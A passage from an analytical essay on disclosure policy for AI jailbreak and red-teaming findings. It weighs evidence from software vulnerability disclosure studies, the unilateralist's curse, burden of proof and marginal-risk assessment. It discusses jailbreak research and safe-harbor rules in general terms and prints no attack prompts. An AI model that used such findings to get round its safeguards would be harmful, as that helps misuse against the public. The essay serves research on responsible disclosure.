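p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

At a p of 10%, private exploitation would have to do nine times as much damage as public exploitation before disclosure paid.

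Rescorla estimated p indirectly. If a program has an enormous number of flaws and researchers find them at random, two people will rarely find the same one. If it has few, the number remaining should fall noticeably as people find and fix them. He examined records of software flaws from the late 1990s and early 2000s and found little sign of such a decline. On the most favourable reading, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that there was no decline at all. In that case, p is close to zero and disclosure only gives attackers something new to use.

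Rescorla then made an assumption that favours disclosure, that attackers eventually rediscover every flaw. Even so, keeping a flaw secret postpones the harm, and economists usually count later harm as smaller. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause 12% more harm than discovery by a benign researcher to justify disclosure. At a rate of 12%, it would have to cause 52% more. Rescorla thought even a 10% difference unlikely, because attackers tend to reveal a flaw by using it, by one estimate within about a month, whereas unpatched computers stay exposed long after the announcement.

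This result is much gloomier than the one in the table above because Rescorla allows that nobody may ever find the flaw, and assumes that many users will keep running the faulty version after the patch appears. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer will eventually find the flaw and that its fix will end the loss for everybody at once.

Much of Rescorla's argument doesn't apply to hosted models, because their customers have no patch to install. He wrote that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive, and that the calculation changes if a vendor can repair a flaw without announcing it. His pessimistic case fits models with downloadable weights well. He also limited his doubt to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might be worthwhile. By that standard, there is a stronger case for publishing a paper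 that reveals a new weakness in how models process instructions than for publishing another rewording of a familiar jailbreak.

The most direct reply came from Ozment, who looked for flaws that people had found more than once. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14 had been reported independently by two or more people while the company was still preparing the patch. Ozment concluded that rediscovery was too common to neglect. The rate is under 8%, and with a p of 8% Rescorla's inequality would still favour silence unless private exploitation did about twelve times as much damage as public exploitation. But Ozment's conclusion holds up because that rate covers only the time Microsoft took to prepare a patch, usually less than three months. If 8% of flaws were rediscovered every three months, more than 70% would be within four years, and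 the condition for disclosure would be much easier to meet. The rate probably does not stay constant, since people find the easy flaws first.

Others attacked the assumption that people find flaws at random. Christopher Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq security mailing list that discoveries tend to cluster, because when someone describes a new type of flaw, many people look for more of that type, and two of them may well find the same one. Thor Simon made a similar objection from his own experience, and Rescorla conceded in his reply that independent rediscovery was an open question and had received too little study. Clustering seems likely in jailbreak research too, since researchers read one another's papers and try variations on them.

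In another exchange with Rescorla, Arnold Reinhold distinguished petty criminals and people showing off from terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments. He thought the dangerous groups were probably collecting flaws for later use, an objection that is strongest for the most serious flaws. An attacker who stores a flaw doesn't reveal it within a month, and a single use at a bad moment could make C_priv very large.

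Ariel Waissbein, whom Rescorla also answered, argued instead that the benefit lies in a security community that learns from its mistakes and develops theories that solve whole classes of problems. This benefit would appear in the design of later programs, so counting the flaws left in an old one would miss it. It is also very hard to measure, so it can't do much to settle the argument by itself.

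### The harm in the status quo

Daniel Whelan (2004) replied to Rescorla with the example of a man bailing out a sinking ship. Water flows in at a constant rate, and after a while the man notices that the level has not dropped. He decides that bailing has no measurable effect and leaves to trim the sails. His mistake is to compare the water with its earlier level instead of the level it would have reached without bailing.

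The present rules also lead to expected losses, so comparing a safe harbor's expected misuse with a world without misuse would repeat the same mistake and always make the safe harbor look like an added danger. When a researcher decides not to test a model because she fears a lawsuit or the loss of her account, the flaw remains. In the worked example, the expected loss is then about 100, the same as if she had found the jailbreak and said nothing, while a private report would have reduced it to 2. If the rules prevented ten such reports a year, they would add about 980 in expected losses.

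That figure is an upper limit, because some of the ten researchers would have found nothing and others would have reported a flaw that somebody else was about to report. For flaws without a fix, the rules may even prevent harm if the researchers would otherwise have published their methods. How much research the rules deter is an empirical question.

Deterrence may also change how researchers disclose what they find. Researchers who report a jailbreak to the developer identify themselves to a company that might sue them or suspend their accounts. Those who fear this may post the jailbreak anonymously instead, which does 20 units of harm in the example rather than 2. So rules against testing can cause some of the careless publication that people use to justify them.

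The harm from deterred research is hard to see because there is no publication to trace it to. When a criminal uses a published jailbreak, investigators may find the paper in his files, and journalists can name its author. But an attack using a flaw that a researcher would have reported, had she not been frightened off, looks like any other, and she may never learn that she could have prevented it. Developers can't count the tests that people decided not to run, although they can count the accounts they suspended.

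### From one finding to a policy

A developer granting a safe harbor has to consider all the findings that will follow, without knowing what they are. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each extra finding brings 1 unit of benefit on average, and that 2% of findings lead to misuse that does 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.4 per finding, so the policy gains an average of 0.6 per finding.

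If each finding also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from disasters is 1 per finding. The policy then goes from gaining 0.6 per finding to losing 0.4.

It would take the developer a long time to learn from experience which of these situations it was in. After 1,000 findings there would still be a 90% chance that no disaster had happened, in which case the policy would appear to have produced a gain of about 600. A good record over a few hundred findings is therefore almost no evidence about disasters, though it is decent evidence about ordinary misuse.

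The disaster risk is probably concentrated in a few findings, so it doesn't have to count against all of them. Suppose that only 1 finding in 100 could contribute to a disaster, and that reviewers can recognise those findings and withhold them. Even if a withheld finding is worth nothing, the policy again gains about 0.59 per finding. It is worthwhile as long as reviewers prevent a little over 40% of the disaster risk. If they caught all the dangerous findings but also withheld ten harmless ones for each of them, the gain would still be about 0.53.

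A developer can protect research in general and still set extra conditions on publishing the gravest findings, such as a working method that removes a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. These conditions should restrict the release of the method and who receives it. Stopping the research itself would leave the flaw for attackers to find, and early knowledge helps defenders most when a flaw is grave. A few tests may need their own conditions if running them would produce dangerous material.

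Someone could object that a disaster probability of 1 in 10,000 is made up. One might equally suppose that each finding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster of the same size, and the two would cancel out. This is a good objection to vague warnings about remote possibilities. A special rule therefore needs a particular reason to think that a kind of finding would help someone cause a disaster more than it would help others prevent one. There is such a reason for a method that gives a small group expert help with a weapon when no developer can yet block it, but not for a method that makes a chatbot swear.

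### When several people hold the same finding

Reviewers can withhold a finding only if everyone who has it complies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a hypothetical case in which a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

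The scientist who talks need not be selfish or unusually reckless. Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world and makes an honest estimate of it, with some random error. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides the matter, and in a larger group the most optimistic estimate is further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is:

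P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten people and a 5% chance each, P is 40%.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that each person become reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the bias toward action. One way is to share information and discuss the decision, although the information about a dangerous finding may itself be unsafe to share. Another is for each person to ask what she should believe if everyone else has decided against publishing. In one of the paper's examples, each of four people should act only if her estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates, whereas someone deciding alone could act on any positive estimate. A third way is to accept the group's decision without accepting its opinion, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974,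 when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference the next year had agreed on guidelines.

If any one of ten people can publish a finding, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of a wrongful publication is 40%. Requiring at least two of them to agree lowers it to 9%. These figures assume independent errors, but people who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance would be 5% whether one person decided or ten.

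If ten researchers found a jailbreak independently, attackers have probably found it too, and an eleventh person who publishes it adds little to what attackers know. The unilateralist's curse is a greater concern when one researcher found the jailbreak and showed it to nine others in confidence. A graded disclosure scheme creates this situation, so it needs an agreed procedure for deciding on wider release as well as a list of trustworthy recipients.

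Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can block an initiative, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group blocks too much. A jailbreak paper may need the consent of a co-author, a university lawyer, an ethics board and the developers of several models. If ten such people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a paper that ought to appear has about a 40% chance of being blocked. Giving every affected developer a veto would therefore replace the risk of publishing too much with the risk of publishing too little.

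Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought that society already limits much of the problem. A chemist can advance a doubtful molecule in drug development because later stages are meant to catch the dangerous ones. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. He expected the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and wrote that future AI belonged to all three. His drug example is less reassuring for published jailbreaks, because no later stage can withdraw the text once strangers have copied it.

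*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, goes much further. It lists people whose defiance did a great deal of good, including Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that plenty of forces, such as civil lawsuits, already discourage acting alone. It argues that a general principle of conformity would discourage it further, so people who want somebody to hold back should argue from the specific harm they expect.

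Bostrom and colleagues had conceded some of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he should not. They suggest people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a hypothetical vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also accept that conformity would make matters worse in a group that is already too timid.

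That concession matters because the two sides disagree, in part, about whether AI researchers are too timid. If developers' terms deter a lot of useful work, asking researchers to be generally more reluctant would make the problem worse. The case for restraint is still strong for a method that could contribute to a disaster and that nobody can fix, but it is weak for a report that a filter sometimes fails. Who votes also matters. If only the people who hold a finding can vote, a developer's employees may outnumber the one outsider who found it, and the customers who bear the risk have no say.

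### Who has to prove the case

When the evidence is this thin, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. Rescorla put that burden on the people who look for flaws. He chose assumptions that favoured them, still found little benefit, and recommended shifting some of the effort elsewhere, though he admitted he could not show that looking for flaws was a bad idea. Someone who put the burden on the critics could have used the same data to recommend continuing the search for flaws.

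It makes sense to assign the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who has the relevant evidence. A developer that wrongly permits a test can withdraw permission the next day, but if it wrongly forbids one, the flaw the test would have found may go unnoticed for months. The developer also has records of how people use its model and what its own testers have found. It is therefore better placed to show that the risk of a test is too high than the researcher is to show that it is low.

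Nobody can reverse the publication of a working method, and the worked example favours silence when no fix is in sight. In that case, the researcher should have to give a specific reason for publishing, perhaps that attackers already use the method or that too many people need it for defence to be told privately. The general value of knowledge is not enough. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work that way, and Armstrong criticised them for it and for relying on reviewers who shared their priorities. Safety procedures designed for ordinary research had not prepared anyone to judge a small chance of an enormous loss. But a researcher often cannot know what attackers are doing, so a developer that wants her to stay silent should have to show an independent reviewer what it knows.

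The timing of harms and benefits also complicates the comparison. An attack that uses a published jailbreak may come within days, while a better training method may take years to emerge from the same research. Discounting makes little difference for a single flaw. At 12% a year, it reduces the harm from secrecy in the worked example from 100 to about 85, which doesn't change the ranking. Discounting matters much more over longer periods, since a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth about 74 today at 3% a year but only about 28 at 12%.

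It is reasonable to discount a distant benefit because it may never arrive, but the harm is uncertain too, since a published jailbreak may attract no attackers. It is a mistake to discount the benefit because nobody will be able to name the people it protected, though this is tempting for a company or an official who will be blamed for a visible attack.

Better records would reduce the need to argue about the burden of proof. Rescorla thought that about five years of careful record-keeping would put the software industry in a much better position to say whether finding flaws was useful. A developer that grants a safe harbor could record when each report arrived, how long the fix took, and whether the same method had already appeared in its logs of suspected misuse. These records would give a rough estimate of the rediscovery rate and show how often a 90-day deadline expires before there is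 a fix.

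## What happened after software flaws were disclosed

Rescorla asked for better records, and software security now has more than twenty years of them. Researchers have used these records to estimate quantities for which the worked example used invented values, such as how many attacks follow a disclosure, how much sooner the vendor fixes the flaw, and how soon somebody else finds it. The main studies count attempted attacks, malicious files or duplicate reports rather than losses, so the size of an effect on these counts may not reflect the amount of harm.

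### Attacks on decoy computers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied traffic to 14 honeypots, or decoy computers, to find out how attackers react when a software flaw is announced. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so the researchers could easily recognise attacks and didn't have to rely on victims to notice and report them. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and counted the attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

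Theory could not predict the overall effect of disclosing a software flaw. Publication informs more attackers and makes attack tools easier to get, but it also leads some users to protect themselves, so attacks succeed less often. A patch also has mixed effects, since it protects everyone who installs it but shows attackers what it repairs.

The researchers used flaws that were still secret as a comparison group, because attacks in general rose and fell over the year for unrelated reasons. Measured this way, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also announces it, added 0.25, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. Attackers also seemed to learn from patches, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch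 and 40 days after when there was none.

Other analyses of the same data produced different results for patches. When the researchers compared each flaw only with itself, patching seemed to increase attacks. When they also accounted for the time since publication, patching a known flaw seemed to prevent about 31 attacks per computer per day, which is hard to take literally because the average flaw drew fewer than one. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so a few frequently attacked flaws strongly influence every estimate. But attacks increased after publication in all of these analyses, and that is the most credible result.

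Rescorla's argument depended on the possibility that nobody else would ever have found the flaw. Arora and colleagues could not test this. They drew their sample from a catalogue of published flaws, so every flaw they classed as secret later became public. They also acknowledge that honeypots miss attackers who target a particular organisation.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the flaw is publicly disclosed. These attacks are hard to study because nobody knows to look for them at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found them afterwards using records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers with the owners' consent. Starting from a list of disclosed flaws, they identified the malicious files that exploited each one, then searched several years of download records for the earliest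 copy of each file. If a copy had reached someone's computer before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

Researchers who studied data from 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used this way. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months, which is far longer than the estimate of about a month that Rescorla used. Long private exploitation strengthens the case for finding flaws early. But most of these attacks were small. Fifteen of the 18 flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the computers, although the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines before anyone detected it.

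The number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure, but the researchers measured attacks differently before and after. For the period after disclosure, they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software. Symantec could write a detection rule only once it knew about an attack, so for the earlier period they counted downloads of files later found to be malicious. Attackers could escape that count by altering each copy of a file, which is the main reason it missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had found. The change in measurement could easily explain a doubling, but it is much less likely to explain an increase of several orders of magnitude.

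Even if attacks really did increase that much, we would not know how much the harm increased. An intruder who uses a secret flaw to rob one chosen company may do more damage than thousands of automated attempts that antivirus software blocks. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much of the increase disclosure caused. Some of these flaws may have become public because people noticed the attacks, and attacks that were already increasing might have continued to increase without any announcement.

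Some attackers seem to act in anticipation of disclosure. Before the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, someone sent the malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks leading up to the flaw's disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to exploit the flaw as much as possible before it was patched. In 2004 an attacker released the Witty worm less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, which led to suspicions that he had a working exploit ready and was waiting. A researcher who announces her publication date may therefore prompt attackers who already have the method to use it, even if she reveals nothing about how it works.

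### Full and limited disclosure

To learn which kind of disclosure is better, researchers need to compare flaws that were disclosed in different ways, because comparing attacks before and after disclosure cannot show this. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software vendor or to security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for an LSE blog.

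Full disclosure led to earlier attacks, which spread faster and reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. An earlier study of 960 clients, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slightly lower total under immediate disclosure.

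Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because defenders reacted sooner. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so an early end suggests that firms had installed countermeasures. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from attackers' behavior and did not observe the countermeasures directly. Attackers may also have moved on because other attackers had already taken over the easiest targets. Mitra and Ransbotham do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, but say they have measured a trade-off that security staff can plan for.

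The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when fewer computers are protected. If attackers make 1,000 attempts when 80% of computers lack protection, about 800 would succeed, compared with about 300 if they wait until only 30% lack it. Full disclosure makes attacks come earlier, but by warning defenders it may also shorten the period when most computers are unprotected. The study's alerts record attempts but not whether they succeeded, so they can't show which effect is larger.

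The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, and they may have chosen differently for different kinds of flaw. A researcher might go public at once because the vendor ignored her, or because the flaw was so simple that secrecy seemed pointless. In either case, the flaw would be easier to attack however she disclosed it. The alerts may also bias the results, since a monitoring system cannot detect an attack until someone has written a rule for it. If full disclosure helps people write those rules sooner, attacks will appear to begin sooner even when they do not. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University course summary, so they predate much of today's automatic updating.

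### Working attack code

Someone who discloses a flaw may describe it in general terms or publish code that exploits it. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* covers the publication of exploit code, which is closer to publishing a working jailbreak. When exploit code appeared before a patch, attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days. In about nine of the 15 months that the company analysed, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead in the other six.

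The 47 days can't all be attributed to the publication of code. People may write code early for flaws that are easiest to exploit or that criminals are already using, and attackers would do well with those flaws even without published code. Kenna also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to patch faster. Still, the result is consistent with ready-made code mainly helping people who could not have written it.

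Withholding exploit code may not delay others for long. Bilge and Dumitras describe research by Stefan Frei that used three exploit archives popular with hackers to study flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. For 15% of the flaws with known exploits, an exploit already existed on the day of disclosure, and 94% of exploits appeared within 30 days. Many of these exploits only demonstrated a flaw, and attackers did not always use them. But a researcher who described a flaw and withheld her code could usually expect that if anyone was going to write an exploit, it would exist within a month. That month was valuable mainly if a patch was ready and users could install it.

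### How much sooner the fix arrives

Supporters of full disclosure accept that it attracts attackers but say it forces vendors to act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this with records from CERT/CC, the coordinating centre, and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A 2010 version of the study also found that disclosure speeds up patching. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

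Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of the flaws. If so, reporting a flaw through a respected intermediary may bring some of the benefit of publicity without informing attackers.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long the flaws in this group's data from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. The unadjusted comparison of public and private disclosure went against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors act faster. This need not contradict the statistical result. If people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, private reports will seem to work faster even though publicity speeds up the repair of any given flaw. The estimate of 29 days therefore depends on how well the group adjusted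 for such differences.

The worked example assumed that publication would bring a fix after two months instead of three, a saving close to what Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found. In that example, saving one month is not enough to justify immediate publication. At the example's rediscovery rate of 5% a month, a private report leads to more harm than immediate publication only if the private fix takes nearly ten months, almost eight months longer than the fix after publication. The evidence better supports a credible deadline, which can put pressure on the vendor without giving attackers any information while the vendor works on a fix.

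Vendors have become used to this arrangement. In 2012 they had a patch available within a day of the public announcement for more than 80% of flaws in one group of applications, up from slightly more than 60% in 2007, according to Dark Reading's report of figures from the security firm Secunia. Because the announcement and the patch now usually arrive together, the old choice between full disclosure and secrecy has partly disappeared.

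A patch protects only people who install it, so releasing one 29 days earlier does little for someone who waits six months to install it. Duo reported that Kenna's customers patched 78% of high-risk flaws within six months, but that more than 13% were still unpatched a year after the fix came out. Companies that do not pay for help with patching may well be slower. Bilge and Dumitras mention two reasons for the delay. A typical Windows user had to manage 14 different update mechanisms, and more than 10% of security patches contained faults of their own.

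### How often two people find the same flaw

The best-known estimates of the rediscovery rate come from two 2017 studies, which support different conclusions. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 flaws for which a private group had built exploits between 2002 and 2016. They code-named the group Busby and treated it as a stand-in for a national government. The average flaw became public after 6.9 years, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

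Exploits' lifespans varied widely around the average. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs disappeared sooner than others. This makes it hard for someone who finds a flaw to judge how long it will stay secret.

The other study is by Herr, Schneier and Morris, whose report *Taking Stock* the Belfer Center published. They looked for flaws that more than one party had found in three widely used products and in OpenSSL, a program library that encrypts internet traffic. Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, presented both studies together at a security conference, with these figures for each product:

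| Product | Years | Flaws in the sample | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2.4% |
| All four | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 10.1% |

The overall figure depends heavily on Chrome, which made up about two thirds of the sample. The rate for the other three products was 17.6%. The general estimate in the presentation was 10–15%.

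The studies' results differ partly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart recorded a rediscovery only when a flaw in one private collection became public. They had no way of knowing whether a foreign intelligence service had also found the flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, on the American government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, makes the similar point that how often secret flaws become public is not quite what most worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and his co-authors counted any flaw that several parties had found, whether or not a finder intended to attack anyone.

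The flaws were different too. The private group needed flaws it could build exploits on, and it had reason to prefer ones that would last. Many researchers study Chrome, Firefox and Android, and many of them look for the same kinds of mistake. Brown, whose firm Exodus sells exploits, told Motherboard that in his experience a secret flaw lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most. He knows the market through his work, but his figures were an impression rather than a count.

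The share of flaws found independently also depends heavily on the period of observation. In the private collection, outsiders had found under 1% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% over the whole life of the data, so a short count can make a flaw look safely hidden when a longer one would not. In the other study, two people could usually find the same flaw independently only until the vendor repaired and announced it. Many of these duplicate discoveries probably came within months, in which case a rate per year would be higher than the table suggests.

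The difference is large enough to reverse the decision in the worked example, where silence did less harm than immediate publication at a rate of about 6% a year. Treating the percentages in the table as yearly rates puts the harm from silence at about 24 using the rate for all four products and about 51 using the rate for Android, compared with 20 for immediate publication.

### Whether flaws run out

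Rescorla had doubts partly because programs might contain too many flaws for repairs to make a noticeable difference. How often people independently find the same flaw gives a rough indication of whether they do. Suppose two teams each find 10 flaws in the same program by searching at random. They should have about two in common if the program has 50 equally visible flaws, but usually none if it has 1,000.

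A low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are plentiful, that each flaw is hard to find, or that the teams were looking in different places. In their presentation, Ablon and Bogart gave the first two explanations and said that either would weaken the case for prompt disclosure. Repairing one of many flaws gives little protection, and a flaw that is hard to find is unlikely to be found by anyone else soon.

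Ozment had already disputed Rescorla's evidence on rediscovery. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), he and Stuart Schechter asked whether software becomes more secure with age. According to Bilge and Dumitras, they concluded that disclosing flaws does improve a system's security, while Rescorla, using more limited data, had not found equally strong evidence. This result is important evidence against the view that the supply of flaws is practically endless, but it does not make every search for them worthwhile. A mature program that changes slowly may run low on flaws, while one that adds code every week gains them as fast as people remove them.

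Disclosure can also hurt attackers even when many other flaws remain to be found. Some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments and stop if a patch appears. Each disclosure then cuts the seller's income and forces the flaw's users to buy or find another. An attacker with a large budget can afford to do this, but a small criminal group may not be able to.

### Faster attacks and discovery in bulk

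Defenders now seem to have much less time to act after a flaw is disclosed than they once did. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, reported in CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The mean time before exploitation fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

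These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they do not mean that attackers use a typical flaw within a month. The government may also have become faster at adding flaws to its catalogue, and some of the increase in exploitation may reflect a larger number of disclosed flaws. The figures do not show how much of the change is due to AI. But whatever the cause, a company that takes six months to install a patch is more exposed if attackers exploit the flaw within days.

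AI tools that find flaws in bulk could also change the other quantities. The rediscovery rates above come from 2016 and earlier, before language models could search code for flaws. If thousands of people point the same few models at the same programs, their discoveries will probably overlap more than those of experts using their own methods. Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws in the Fable 5 demonstration. If so, keeping quiet about those flaws would have protected the owners of the affected software only briefly. The worked example's rate of 5% a month was far above what either study found for software as a whole, but it may become realistic for flaws that a popular model can find.

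Vendors may receive more reports than they can handle. Suppose a vendor can repair 50 flaws a month but receives 100 reports a month, and deals with them in order of arrival. After three months it has 150 unrepaired flaws, which is three months' work. Every flaw reported after that will miss a 90-day deadline, even if each repair takes only an hour of a programmer's time. Threatening to publish will not help unless the vendor can hire more people or use AI to write and check the patches. It may do harm by making the vendor repair the flaws with the nearest deadlines before the most dangerous ones.

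The people who install patches have limited time too. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when many flaws became public at once, and their LSE summary warns that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened. Someone with hundreds of AI-found flaws therefore has reason to agree with the vendor on an order of release, starting with the flaws attackers are most likely to find themselves. Releasing them all on one date would be simpler, but it would leave every customer with hundreds of patches to install while attackers chose which flaws to exploit.

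Longer deadlines would give vendors more time to clear their backlogs of reported flaws, but would also give attackers more time to find the same flaws with the same tools. No single deadline resolves this conflict, so a researcher could reasonably allow much more time for a flaw that took unusual skill to find than for one that a cheap model found in an afternoon.

### What carries over to AI models

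The findings about attackers are the most likely to hold for AI models. Some attackers follow disclosures closely, and working code seems to help them. A jailbreak may be even easier to reuse than exploit code, because it can be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. A published jailbreak prompt would therefore probably be used much sooner than the 16 or 40 days that passed before the first attack on a honeypot. But getting a forbidden answer from a chatbot is only one step towards harming someone, whereas a successful software exploit may give the attacker immediate access to the victim's computer. So counts of attempted jailbreaks would be an even worse measure of losses than counts of attempted break-ins are.

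A hosted model has two advantages over ordinary software. Its developer repairs it in one place, whereas ordinary software depends on companies to install patches, and they leave 13% of high-risk flaws open for a year. Attackers also learn less from the repair, because they can take a software patch apart to see what it changed but can discover a new filter on a hosted model only by testing which requests it blocks. Attacks may increase after a secret software flaw is patched, and any such increase should be smaller for a hosted model. Neither advantage applies to models with downloadable weights.

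Mitra and Ransbotham's most encouraging result, that full disclosure makes attacks start and end sooner without increasing their total, depends on defenders having an effective countermeasure. Attacks ended early because they stopped working. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness that no developer can remove, attackers who start sooner have no reason to stop sooner, so publication could increase the total. The 29-day gain in patching also depends on the vendor knowing how to fix the flaw.

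Software rediscovery rates are especially hard to apply to jailbreaks, because nobody has settled what counts as the same jailbreak. If two researchers report the same faulty line of code, one correction deals with both reports. Two jailbreak prompts may share no words but work for the same reason, so a filter may stop one and miss the other. Rediscovery will look rare if one counts each wording separately, and much more common if one counts underlying techniques. Whether secrecy works depends on how often others rediscover the technique, since an attacker needs a working method, not the researcher's exact words. For widely used chatbots, which many people can easily test, the rates for Firefox and Android are probably a better starting point than the rate for Busby's private collection.

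The evidence that fixes make old software safer may not apply to models either. A software company usually keeps most of its code, including the fixes, in the next version. An AI developer may replace a model with a newly trained one that has lost the old weakness, kept it or acquired a different one. A jailbreak report has lasting value mainly if the developer turns it into a test for every later model.

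## Measuring how much a finding about an AI model helps misuse

Researchers can measure how much more a person can do after reading about a jailbreak by giving the finding to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Software records can't measure this, because they only show how many attacks follow a disclosure. Experiments so far have tested access to whole models, not to a published finding, so the evidence about findings is indirect.

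### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The usual method is to assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. This method comes from a dispute about models with downloadable weights. Critics had pointed out that such a model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. The same information was on the internet, so this alone did not show that the model made anyone more dangerous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses marginal risk to assess open models.

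Kapoor and colleagues propose a method with six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that already exists and the defences against it. Next, she looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states her assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they could not establish by themselves that open models had increased it.

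Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two examples. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and would need redoing for today's, which are much better at finding flaws. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let someone with no expertise make pictures of a chosen victim, and few defences work.

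The same steps apply to a safety finding. A sound test needs a comparison group without the finding, because some attackers would succeed anyway. That group needs every other tool an attacker could get, including web search, older jailbreaks and open models with their safeguards removed. The test also needs a task that resembles the real harm, because a forbidden answer may be of little practical use.

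The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose ten published jailbreaks all unlock the same ability. Each adds nothing to the other nine, so a reviewer who judged them one at a time could approve all ten. But attackers would be worse off if researchers had published none of them. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field helps avoid this mistake. For a safe harbor, that means comparing the tools attackers have with the tools they would have had if the protected researchers had published nothing.

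Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against the added risk or count the cost of keeping a model closed.

### Novices in a laboratory

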